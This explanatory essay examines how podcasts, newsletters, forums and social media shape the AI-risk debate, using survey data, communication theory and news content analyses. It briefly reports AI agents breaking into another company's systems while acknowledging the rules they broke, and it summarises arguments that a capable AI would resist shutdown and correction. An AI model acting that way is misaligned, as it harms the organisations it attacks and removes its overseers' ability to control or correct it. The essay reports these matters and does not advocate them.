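# How podcasts, newsletters and social media shape the debate on AI risk

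## The channels, the people who use them and what they disagree about

The debate on AI risk is a public argument about what harm artificial intelligence could do and what companies and governments should do about it. It ranges from present harms, such as bias, fraud and lost jobs, to extinction risk, the claimed chance that a future AI system will kill all or nearly all people. Part of this debate takes place in academic journals. Much of the rest takes place on podcasts, in newsletters, on internet forums, X (formerly Twitter) and YouTube, and in statements that employees of AI companies publish under their own names. Here, "channel" means any such non-academic route from a speaker to an audience.

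One weekend in September 2026 illustrates how these routes connect. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the frontier laboratories (the companies that train the most capable AI models). He published an essay calling for a global slowdown and outside audits. *A roundtable on the rapid acceleration of AI*, a US public radio discussion by Detrow, Kurtzleben and colleagues, reported that leaders of several other large AI companies then signalled agreement, the investor and White House adviser David Sacks objected on social media, and President Donald Trump wrote a post calling doomsaying about AI a hoax. None of them needed an editor's permission, and reporters explained the exchange to everybody else afterwards.

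### What each channel is

Newspapers and journals check a writer's work before publishing it. A newspaper editor commissions a story, cuts it to about a thousand words and expects the reporter to ring the people it criticises. Subscribers and advertisers pay for this. A journal editor sends a manuscript to anonymous specialists, who may take months or turn it down. Libraries and research grants cover the cost, and few people outside the field read the result. Podcasts, newsletters and social media drop most of these checks, though they do not all drop the same ones.

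A podcast is a recorded conversation, usually between a host and a guest. The host chooses the guest and decides what to cut, and advertisers fund most of the larger shows. Episodes can run for hours. According to Michigan Public's *How popular podcasts became a political must-stop, even in an off-election year* (2025), the comedian Theo Von talked for two hours with Congressman Ro Khanna, who spoke at length about AI and its regulation, among other things. Shawn Ryan, a former Navy SEAL, interviewed Governor Gavin Newsom of California for four hours. A guest can lay out a long argument in full, and often nobody contradicts him. Bloomberg reporter Davey Alba and her colleagues studied the shows that built support for Trump among young men in 2024. In CJR's *Q&A* (2025), she described them as a layer on top of ordinary reporting, in which the host pulls up an article and riffs on it but does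 not confront the guest with outside facts.

Her evidence comes from entertainment shows, and it fits specialist ones less well. Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers and executives on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*. In April 2023 he spent about four hours putting objections to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone. Patel's audience is far smaller than Joe Rogan's and much closer to the AI industry. Rogan's material reached almost a quarter of Americans in one week of 2025, according to the BBC's *Social media now main source of news in US, research suggests*.

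Newsletters are emailed to people who have signed up for them. The writer is usually also the editor, and on platforms such as Substack some readers pay a subscription. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises new research in *Import AI*. He needed nobody's permission to start it, whereas a newspaper would hesitate to give a founder of an AI company a regular column on AI. *Astral Codex Ten*, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, carries essays of several thousand words on AI and many other subjects. In *Open Thread 413*, Alexander told readers that most of it is free and some is for subscribers only, and pointed them to a discussion board and to meetups around the world. Readers this involved remember last month's instalment, so a writer can build an argument over a year. But in Pew Research Center's *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results*, 62% of those who get news from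 newsletters said they usually leave most of the ones they receive unread.

Forum readers can also write. LessWrong, the most important forum for AI risk, takes posts of any length. Its members vote posts up or down and argue underneath, so votes and moderators do much of an editor's work after publication. Yudkowsky founded the site in 2009. It was nearly dead by 2016, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, whose team revived it and now runs it. Donors fund Lightcone, and its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* set a goal of $2 million for a year's operations. The same appeal listed work on the website of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and on the online materials for a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. LessWrong publishes dissent, but the people who run it are not neutral. General forums draw a wider public. Pew Research Center's *What is your civic personality?* found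 that 9% of US adults regularly get news on Reddit, and 18% of those under 30 do.

A post on X can be as short as one sentence. Nobody reviews posts beforehand, and software decides who sees them, partly based on how others have reacted. Advertisers and paying subscribers fund the platform. X counts each display of a post as a "view", known in the trade as an impression, whether or not anyone reads it. Yudkowsky and Guillaume Verdon both argue with their critics there. Verdon, a physicist, helped start effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, under the name "Beff Jezos". About 84% of US adults use YouTube and 70% use Facebook, but fewer than half use X, according to Pew Research Center's *What’s your civic personality?*. If X has an outsized part in the debate on AI risk, the most likely reason is that researchers, reporters and officials read one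 another's posts there.

YouTube overlaps with podcasting, since many hosts also film their shows. CJR noted that Rogan's interview with Trump before the 2024 election drew fifty million viewers there. YouTube also has its own form, the scripted explainer, a video of ten minutes to an hour that illustrates one idea. Robert Miles makes explainers about AI safety for people with no background in it, and the channel Rational Animations has turned essays by Yudkowsky into cartoons. Video-makers act as their own editors and earn money from advertising, viewers' donations and sponsors. YouTube's recommendations can also bring in viewers who weren't looking for the subject.

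Employees may make public statements in resignation posts on X, essays or letters with many signatures. Examples include the 2024 appeal for a "right to warn" and the researcher Jacob Coxon's announcement in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. Nobody pays employees for these statements, and they may lose their jobs or shares by making them. Confidentiality agreements limit what they can disclose, so readers have to judge a warning largely by the position of the person who gives it. Most of the public hears about the statements from newspapers or broadcasters.

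### How many people get news this way

The most detailed recent figures come from Pew Research Center's *Where Americans are getting their news in the digital age*, which reports an August 2026 survey of how often US adults get news from each digital source.

| Source of news | Often | Sometimes | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| News websites or apps | 27% | 39% | 66% |
| Social media | 26% | 33% | 59% |
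| Email newsletters | 8% | 26% | 34% |
| Podcasts | 10% | 22% | 32% |
| AI chatbots | 3% | 12% | 15% |

The figure for social media jumped only recently. *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2025) put it at 53% in both 2020 and 2025. The share who call social media an important way to keep up with the news has also grown, from 43% in 2022 to 58% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing Share of Americans Say Social Media Is an Important News Source* (2026). The 2026 share was 76% among adults under 30 and 41% among those 65 and over. The share of adults who regularly get news from YouTube grew from 23% in 2020 to 34% in 2026.

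Whether social media have overtaken television as a source of news depends on what people are asked. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, social media and video networks led television in the United States by 54% to 50%, the BBC reported. In Pew's August 2026 survey, television was still ahead, with 63% of adults getting news from it at least sometimes.

In 2025, 21% of US adults regularly got news from "news influencers" on social media, as did 38% of those under 30. According to Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet*, 52% of people who get news this way believe that most of the influencers they use have no connection to a news organisation, while 10% believe that most have one. Pew also found that 52% of users aged 50 and over gave shared opinions or values as a major reason for using influencers, compared with 35% of younger users. Younger users were more likely than older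 ones to say that influencers entertain them.

All of these figures are self-reported and concern news in general. A regular podcast listener may never have heard a podcast about AI, so the figures give an upper limit on the audience for arguments about AI risk but little indication of its actual size.

### Three positions

Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk of extinction first. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), starts from how developers train modern AI systems. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system's behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they cannot read from those numbers what it will pursue in circumstances that the training did not cover. If such a system became much more capable than people and its aims differed from theirs, almost any aim would give it reason to acquire resources and to stop anyone from switching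 it off. Its makers would have no second try, because the system could defeat attempts to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should halt the AI race by international agreement.

Many people share the worry but are less certain. Detrow and colleagues reported that one Anthropic employee put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei wants to slow the work down, not abandon it. Both the certain and the less certain can cite an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agents acknowledged that they were not supposed to break the rules but did so anyway. This is decent evidence that instructions alone do not control such systems, but much weaker evidence that a later system would kill everyone. Most critics dispute the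 second inference.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender put present harms first. When an open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, they and two co-authors replied that the harm comes from companies, not from imagined minds. They said that companies take people's data, exploit workers and flood the public with synthetic text and images, and that lawmakers should regulate that conduct now. Critics of this kind say that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers and reporters, who have limited time. They also say it advertises the companies' products, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful.

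People who fear extinction reply that some remedies, such as compulsory testing and legal liability for developers, would help prevent both extinction and present harms. They add that some prominent people who raise the alarm have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google so that he could speak freely. This is a fair defence of individuals, but not of the companies. Experiments can test whether worry about extinction actually reduces worry about present harms.

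Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, made the accelerationist case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Accelerationists want developers to build AI faster and believe restrictions do more harm than good. Andreessen credits intelligence with improving human life and expects AI to supply more of it. He argues that AI has no motive to kill because it is mathematics and code that people run, without an evolved drive to survive. He attributes the alarm to sincere believers and to businesses that would profit from rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. He worries most that China might get ahead in AI.

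Much of this had reached the White House by September 2026. Trump treats AI as a contest with China. Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", and Sacks argued that they could slow down whenever they liked, without Washington's help. According to Detrow and colleagues, the companies answer that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might be better off if all slowed down, but any company that slows down alone loses the lead. That explains why a sincere company would ask for rules, but the dilemma doesn't determine which rules are right, and the same companies spend heavily on lobbying for protection from legal liability. Gebru and Sacks would agree that corporate warnings deserve suspicion, but she wants the law to bind these companies more tightly, while he fears that new law would entrench them.

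### From 2014 to the autumn of 2026

The entries from December 2025 onwards draw on Detrow and colleagues.

- 2014: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book on machines that surpass human intelligence and escape control.
- 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter on safe and beneficial AI. In December Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI.
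- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause.
- May 2023: Hinton left Google. Laboratory heads and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that set extinction risk from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
- November 2023: Britain held the first AI Safety Summit. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days.
- June 2024: Current and former laboratory employees published the "right to warn" letter.
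- April 2025: *AI 2027* appeared.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares published their book.
- December 2025: Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.
- June 2026: A further order created a voluntary government review of new models before release.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
- September 2026: Amodei called for a slowdown, and Trump called the doomsaying a hoax.

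### Whose minds might change

An argument can spread widely through these channels without changing what anyone thinks or does. For the public, the question is whether exposure changes what people believe about the dangers of AI and how much the subject matters to them compared with prices, health care or immigration. For officials, who have to be judged by their actions as well as their statements, the question is whether a podcast, an essay or a shift in opinion alters a bill, an order or a vote. For AI researchers, it is whether the channels change their estimates of the risk, or their choice of what to work on and for whom.

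## What communication theory predicts

Social scientists studied how arguments in the media affect voters or laws long before podcasts existed. Most of their evidence comes from American newspapers, television and elections. They didn't develop their theories with AI in mind, but five of the theories make definite predictions about it, and they differ on what an argument will change.

### Agenda-setting and framing

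Agenda-setting is the media's effect on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) tested the idea with data from the 1968 presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also sorted the political news in nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts by subject and prominence. Voters most often named the issues that received the most prominent coverage. The correlation was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

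That number is less impressive than it looks. McCombs and Shaw compared only the main campaign issues, of which their tables list five, and on so short a list one or two dominant subjects can produce most of the match. They also compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so they couldn't tell whether a person who read more about crime worried more about it. They acknowledged that the correlations do not prove the effect. They did find evidence against one alternative explanation, that voters noticed only the news about their own candidate. If that were true, that news should have matched their priorities best, but among the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate, the news as a whole matched better in 18 of 24 comparisons.

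If agenda-setting works for AI risk, months of heavy coverage should increase the share of people who name AI as an important problem, even if they think it no more dangerous than before. The effect should also be larger for extinction than for job loss, because people can see layoffs at their own firm but have no first-hand experience of extinction. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) argues that media have more influence over issues that people could not otherwise observe. It would count against the theory if a long surge in coverage left AI no higher among people's concerns, or if concern began to rise before the coverage started.

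A single podcast is unlikely to have this effect. In 1968 the nine outlets supplied almost all the political news in Chapel Hill, and they largely agreed about which stories were major. Joe Rogan's listeners and LessWrong's readers do not share a comparable set of sources.

Later researchers also asked which features of an issue the media stress. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) acknowledged that this brought agenda-setting closer to framing, which means presenting an issue so that one cause, harm or remedy stands out. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. American reporters using the Cold War frame treated a foreign civil war as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their aggression and presented American support for the other side as the solution.

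The main positions on AI risk fit the same scheme.

| | Extinction risk | Present harms | Accelerationist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI that people cannot control | Data taken from people, exploited workers, synthetic text and images | Slow progress and a possible Chinese lead |
| Cause | Developers cannot write or inspect a system's goals | The law does not restrain companies | Alarmists, and firms that want rules their rivals cannot afford |
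| Judgement | The race endangers everyone | Companies profit at other people's expense | Delay deprives people of AI's benefits |
| Remedy | An international halt | Regulation of companies' conduct now | Faster development |

Entman's main evidence that frames matter is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also comes to 200 on average. When the researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but only 22% did when they described the same outcomes as deaths.

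In this test, "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same outcome, but in the debate on AI, Yudkowsky and Gebru make different claims about the world. A listener who changes her mind after hearing one of them may have learned something rather than just reacted to the wording. Entman's AIDS example is a closer parallel. Most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

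Framing theory predicts that two people who worry equally about AI will want different laws if one has heard mostly about extinction and the other mostly about fraud. If they want the same laws, the frames made no difference. Framing also works by leaving options out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American news presented a choice between going to war soon and trying sanctions first, and hardly anyone in the coverage argued for negotiation. If every programme about AI describes a race with China, listeners may never consider an international halt. But Entman warned that a frame in a text does not guarantee influence on the audience, because readers interpret it through ideas they already hold. Counting the frames in a podcast therefore shows which ones listeners could have picked up, but not whether they did.

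### Opinion leaders and party cues

The two-step flow is the idea that media reach most people through better-informed intermediaries, or opinion leaders. It came from research on the 1940 presidential election by Paul Lazarsfeld's team at Columbia University, which found that voters often said conversations had influenced them more than radio or newspapers. In *His Master's Voice*, Lazarsfeld's colleague Katz (2022) recalled that this finding led to a suspicion that the people who influenced others in everyday life also paid more attention to political messages in the media.

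*Personal Influence* (1955), by Katz and Lazarsfeld, used interviews with about 700 women in Decatur, Illinois, to study influence over shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. It compared the leaders in each area by stage of life, social status and sociability. Leadership depended on the subject, and the woman others consulted about films was usually not the one they consulted about public affairs. Katz, who had worked at the research bureau where the two-step flow hypothesis originated, reviewed the research in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) and judged the hypothesis largely corroborated, though much refined.

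If the two-step flow theory is right, and ideas from the media reach many people through acquaintances who follow it closely, a specialist podcast could influence many people who never listen to it. A programmer might hear Dwarkesh Patel argue with Yudkowsky for four hours and describe the conversation to her brother, who would never listen to it himself. People who know a listener should then hold views closer to those expressed on the show than similar people who don't know one. Researchers would find it hard to show that the podcast caused this, since friends tend to resemble each other anyway. The theory would look wrong for AI if most people got the arguments directly from YouTube's recommendations and seldom discussed them.

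Unlike opinion leaders, who usually know the people they influence, politicians can influence millions of strangers. Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for a signal from a trusted politician or expert that people rely on instead of working out an issue themselves. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (Zaller, 1992) builds a theory of public opinion around such cues, called the Receive-Accept-Sample model. In this model, people receive a political message only if they pay enough attention. They may resist a message that conflicts with their existing leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict, according to an axiom quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture. When a pollster asks for their opinion, they average whatever considerations come to mind rather than recalling a settled view.

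The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is therefore the chance of receiving it multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received. Take some invented figures for a warning about AI from a politician of the other party:

| Attention to politics | Receive the warning | Accept it if received | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 30% |
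| High | 90% | 20% | 18% |

Moderately attentive people move most, because few inattentive people hear the warning and most of the attentive recognise it as coming from the other side. *The RAS Model*, a test of Zaller's theory, reports his prediction that when two sides campaign with comparable visibility, opinion instead divides along party lines, most of all among the most aware.

Trump gave such a cue in September 2026 when he called doomsaying about AI a hoax. If leading Democrats consistently say the opposite, Republicans who follow politics should become less worried about AI and Democrats who follow politics more worried, while people who ignore politics should hardly change their views. If views shifted similarly in both parties, or changed most among people who had heard neither side, that would count against the theory.

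Twenty years later, Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, used a 2008 survey to illustrate how positions on unrelated issues go together. Among the best-informed quarter of registered voters, 63% of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq favoured government action on global warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. Since little about Iraq bears on the climate, these voters may have taken both positions from their party, but Zaller conceded that a survey at one point in time cannot rule out that they reasoned from their own values.

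He also scaled back his original claims. Politicians often choose a position by guessing what the public wants, so voters also influence leaders. And he accepted Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters repeat their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when choosing a candidate. If that holds for AI, polls could show a wide gap between the parties without any politician gaining or losing many votes over the issue.

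### Problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed Washington insiders to find out why government takes up some ideas and ignores others. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams of activity that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix, often after an accident or bad figures. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, sometimes years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood.

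According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), Kingdon's central claim is that an idea can get onto the agenda when the streams converge during a brief "policy window". A crisis or a policy entrepreneur may open the window. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, quotes Kingdon's definition of policy entrepreneurs, which covers advocates for proposals or for the prominence of an idea. The theory is mainly about what officials consider seriously, and a bill that gets that far can still fail.

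An event like the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 can supply a problem, but on Kingdon's account it leads to a law only if somebody has a workable proposal ready and politicians have reason to adopt it. An essay might help by presenting the break-in as a sign of worse to come, or by circulating the proposal beforehand. But Kingdon thought the media seldom had an independent effect on the government's agenda. He found that they mostly reported what government was already doing, and that their most spectacular stories tended to come late, after officials had settled much of the matter.

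His account is difficult to refute, because after almost any law passes a historian can find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood. A fair test would have to specify the window in advance. An AI law with no recognised problem or earlier proposal behind it would count against the account. If several serious incidents coincided with finished bills and a willing majority, and still no law passed, the account would be incomplete.

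Other researchers have found more media influence than Kingdon did. Walgrave and Van Aelst compared 19 studies of whether media affect political agendas in ordinary times. Almost half found a strong effect, four a considerable one, three a weak one and four hardly any. Much of the disagreement came from what each researcher measured. All those who found strong effects counted largely symbolic acts, such as presidential speeches, while researchers who examined legislation or spending found much less influence. A president mentioning AI a week after a famous podcast is therefore weaker evidence of influence on policy than a change in an order or a budget.

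AI has some of the features that Walgrave and Van Aelst associate with stronger media effects. It is a fairly new issue, and many politicians have no settled position on it and are still looking for information. But Walgrave and Van Aelst also suggest that ambiguous reports full of "ifs and mights" have less effect than reports that define a problem clearly and point to a solution. Honest reporting on extinction risk may therefore have less effect, because it contains many such qualifications.

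### Two routes to policy

In the mass route, voters hear an argument in the media and change their minds, and elected officials respond. In the direct route, the media, or the people who make them, reach officials and researchers directly. An essay can follow both routes at once, but the evidence for each looks very different.

A simple formula gives the size of an effect on the public:

**change in average opinion = share exposed × effect on those exposed**

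Suppose a series of podcasts about extinction risk reaches 10% of adults and increases support for a halt among them by 5 percentage points. If nobody else changes their mind, national support increases by 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 points. The margin of error for a change between two polls of 1,000 people each is about 4.4 points. A pollster would need about 157,000 people in each poll to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a half-point increase.

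Comparing listeners with non-listeners in a single poll wouldn't solve this, because only about 100 of the 1,000 respondents would be listeners. The margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 10 points, twice the size of the effect. Conversation would make the national shift slightly larger. If every listener had two friends who had not heard the podcasts, and passed on a fifth of the effect to each, another 20% of adults would move by 1 point, adding 0.2 points to the national average.

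Half a percentage point of American adults is still about 1.3 million people, who could matter in a close election if they voted on the issue. Lenz's finding gives reason to doubt that they would. Unchanged poll results can rule out a large national effect, but not the possibility that the podcasts changed some people's minds.

Suppose one of the listeners advises the president on AI. Persuading her would not measurably change average opinion, but she may help write the rules that every frontier laboratory has to follow. If an episode has a 10% chance of persuading her, and her new view has a 20% chance of altering national policy, the episode has a 2% chance of doing so. Both starting figures are invented to illustrate why an audience of a few thousand could matter if it included the right people.

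Researchers can use process tracing to study whether a podcast episode influenced policy through an adviser, which polls cannot detect. The method tests a causal claim in a single case by looking for the evidence each step should have left. Researchers would check whether the adviser heard the episode, whether her memos changed afterwards and whether the change appeared in the final order. If the same wording was already in a draft from the month before the episode, the episode cannot have been its source.

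Walgrave and Van Aelst describe some evidence that media can affect officials directly. In an experiment by Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues (1983), policymakers who watched a television news report thought its subject was more important, and government action more urgent, than they had before. Larry Bartels, however, found that *The New York Times* influenced Congress only indirectly, through ABC News. A newsletter might similarly reach a senator through a reporter who reads it.

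But Zaller's theory gives a reason to expect only limited influence on officials and AI researchers. They follow their subject closely, so they should be good at recognising arguments that conflict with their commitments. A podcast is more likely to persuade an adviser who has not yet taken a position than one who has defended a position for years. The undecided adviser will also hear from lobbyists and colleagues, who can arrange to meet her.

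Politicians may also act on a belief about public opinion that is wrong. Walgrave and Van Aelst suggest that a politician who rarely watches television might still respond to it because he expects it to influence voters. Such expectations seem to be common. Boda and Patkos write in *Driven by politics* that politicians tend to believe that media have a major effect on legislative agendas. Zaller describes how John F. Kennedy acted on his belief in 1963 that voters would remove him from office if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time showed no such depth of feeling, though Zaller thinks Kennedy may have been right. A senator could likewise come to believe that podcast listeners had turned against AI companies, and act on that belief before any pollster had asked them.

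### Rival explanations

If a popular podcast discusses the Hugging Face break-in and worry about AI increases the following week, the break-in itself may have caused both. McCombs and Shaw considered this objection to their own results and replied that few voters ever see a presidential candidate in person, so most can learn about a campaign only from the media or from people who follow the media. That reply applies fairly well to the break-in, which almost nobody witnessed, but poorly to AI that people use every day at work. Even for the break-in, it shows only that somebody had to report the event. To attribute the increase in worry to the podcast, a researcher would need to compare people who knew equally much about the break-in and differed only in whether they had heard the episode.

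Those who heard the message would probably have differed in other ways too, because audiences choose what they already agree with. A person who subscribes to a newsletter about extinction risk was probably worried before subscribing. The Chapel Hill comparison, in which voters attended to all the news, does little to address this problem, since those voters had a few outlets to choose from and a listener today has thousands. Interviewing people before and after they subscribe would help, although whatever prompted them to subscribe might also have changed their views. Random assignment is more reliable, because who hears the message then depends only on chance.

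Researchers have done little of this work on the most disputed part of the subject. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, 12.4% used survey experiments and 3.2% analysed news media. Hardly any of the empirical work concerned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. The argument about extinction is about roughly this kind of AI.

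It is also hard to tell from officials' public statements whether media persuaded them, because they may cite media to justify decisions they have already made. A senator who wrote a bill in March can quote an alarming essay from July, and the essay will seem to have inspired the bill. Public praise for a podcast is weak evidence too, because a politician may want to flatter the host or reach his listeners. Private records from before the decision are much better evidence, particularly if they show that the official changed position after reading the essay.

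## What coverage and online discussion say about AI risk

To test agenda-setting or framing on AI, researchers need to know what the media publish about it. They use content analysis, which means sorting texts into categories and counting them. People used to sort the texts by hand. Many researchers now use a language model, which can sort tens of thousands of articles but makes its own errors.

Newspapers carried worries about losing control of AI well before ChatGPT. In 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published an analysis of thirty years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*. They found growing concern about loss of control, along with hope for benefits in fields such as health care, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* by Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026). This trend doesn't show what share of the coverage was about loss of control.

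### How much coverage concerns extinction

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) estimated that share for news outlets in 27 countries. They searched a database of online news for 41 terms, from "ChatGPT" to "driverless car", and kept English-language articles that national outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. They couldn't access about three-quarters of these because of paywalls and dead links, which left 42,853 articles. About 43% came from the United States and none came from Latin America.

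GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, picked out the articles that described effects of AI and summarised each negative effect in a sentence. It found 47,731 negative effects in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand to develop a set of categories, and GPT-4o then assigned every summary to one category.

| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs and the economy, deception, politics) | 50.6% |
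| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (mental health, over-reliance, loss of human qualities) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (child abuse material, hate speech, violence) | 8.3% |
| Existential (extinction or the collapse of civilisation) | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Some articles appear in several rows. Societal risks came up seven times as often as existential ones. The 7.2% for existential risks is a share of only the articles that report some harm, and the share of all 42,853 articles about AI is less than 3%. An article that mentions extinction in passing in its last paragraph counts the same as one entirely about it.

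The table groups harms by kind, not by date, so it only imperfectly compares extinction with present harms. For example, a forecast that AI will replace lawyers counts as a societal risk. Privacy violations and discrimination allow a better comparison, because AI already causes both. Each appeared in about 13% of the articles, nearly twice the share for extinction.

These figures give little support to the complaint that talk of extinction has crowded present harms out of the news. Allaham and colleagues conclude that news media pay more attention to tangible harms than to the dangers that public figures stress. But an average over 34 months could hide a few weeks when extinction dominated, such as those after the open letter of March 2023. The search terms also brought in articles on facial recognition, virtual reality and self-driving cars, which are unlikely to mention extinction. The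 share that discuss extinction may well be higher among articles about the most capable models.

Europe and the Middle East had the most coverage of existential risk, at about 9% of articles, compared with 6.7% in North America. Africa had the least. These figures predate *AI 2027*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and the Hugging Face break-in, so the current shares could be quite different.

### Where automated coding goes wrong

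The researchers checked GPT-4o against their own sorting of the 1,060 summaries, which put 38 under existential risk. Based on their reported error rates, GPT-4o found 36 of those 38 but wrongly added about 12 others, overstating the category by roughly a quarter. If it made the same mistakes in the rest of the articles, the category's true share would be nearer 6% than 7%.

GPT-4o did worse on other categories. It identified only 27% of the summaries about concentrated power, and Allaham and colleagues left that category and five others out of their main results. The table therefore has no row for the complaint that a few companies control AI. Overall, GPT-4o put about 15% of the summaries in a category that the researchers judged plainly wrong.

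The published instructions for GPT-4o also mistakenly define existential threats as unequal access to AI, while the definitions for human coders refer to extinction and the collapse of civilisation. GPT-4o could hardly have found 36 of the 38 cases by following the wrong definition, so either the mistake is only in the published version or GPT-4o relied on the category's name.

Even a perfectly accurate coder would get different totals from different categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same researchers, covers the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It uses the same months and news database as the global study, and GPT-4o again did the coding. Of 31,252 articles, 12,385 reported a harm. The study's seven categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue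 that merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. GPT-4o's agreement with human coders, on the usual score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.60 in the global study.

But the MIT scheme has no separate category for extinction. For example, Allaham and colleagues found a claim in right-leaning American outlets that AI could annihilate "humankind in some sort of existential catastrophe". In the global study, this claim belongs under existential risk. In the six-country study, it goes under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with the complaint that ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to break. In the United States, 20.0% of the articles fell into this broader category, about three times the share that the global study gives for existential risk in North America. The 20% therefore can't be read as the share of articles about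 extinction, because it includes other safety problems.

Warnings about biological weapons cause a similar problem. The global study puts them under content safety and the six-country study puts them under malicious use, although some people fear AI could cause extinction through an engineered pandemic. A high agreement score therefore shows that GPT-4o applied the categories as a person would, but not whether the categories suit the question.

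The six-country study is more useful for comparing countries. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles and 25.1% of Israeli ones. The share of articles mentioning malicious use ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. The researchers say they lack the local knowledge to explain such differences.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

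Both studies used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets by political leaning. Across the 27 countries, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles that reported a harm, and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%. Left-leaning outlets mentioned environmental risk more often, in 2.4% of such articles, compared with 0.7% for right-leaning outlets. Outlets at both ends of the scale reported more risks of most kinds than those rated least biased.

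Geography may explain part of the gap on existential risk. European outlets of all leanings gave the subject more attention than North American ones, and the European sample has about five times as many articles from the right as from the left, while the North American sample has more from the left. Some regional figures also depend on very few articles. For instance, right-leaning outlets led the coverage of existential risk in Asia, but the sample includes only 25 of their articles.

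The American part of the six-country study avoids the problem of geography. It includes 7,893 articles from 69 outlets, but only about 460 are from right-leaning outlets.

| Category in US coverage | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
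| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination, but the two sides had different victims in mind, so the percentages alone don't show which side cared more about racial bias in AI. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT's training data slanted it against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system matched her to a carjacking suspect.

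On the safety of AI systems, the right also wrote about extinction and loss of control, while the left wrote about weak guardrails and unreliable chatbots. This fits the global result, but Allaham and colleagues give these topics as examples and did not count mentions of extinction separately.

Earlier research on political leaning in AI coverage reportedly had mixed results. A 2018 study of British media found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in British headlines about ChatGPT and AI in 2023.

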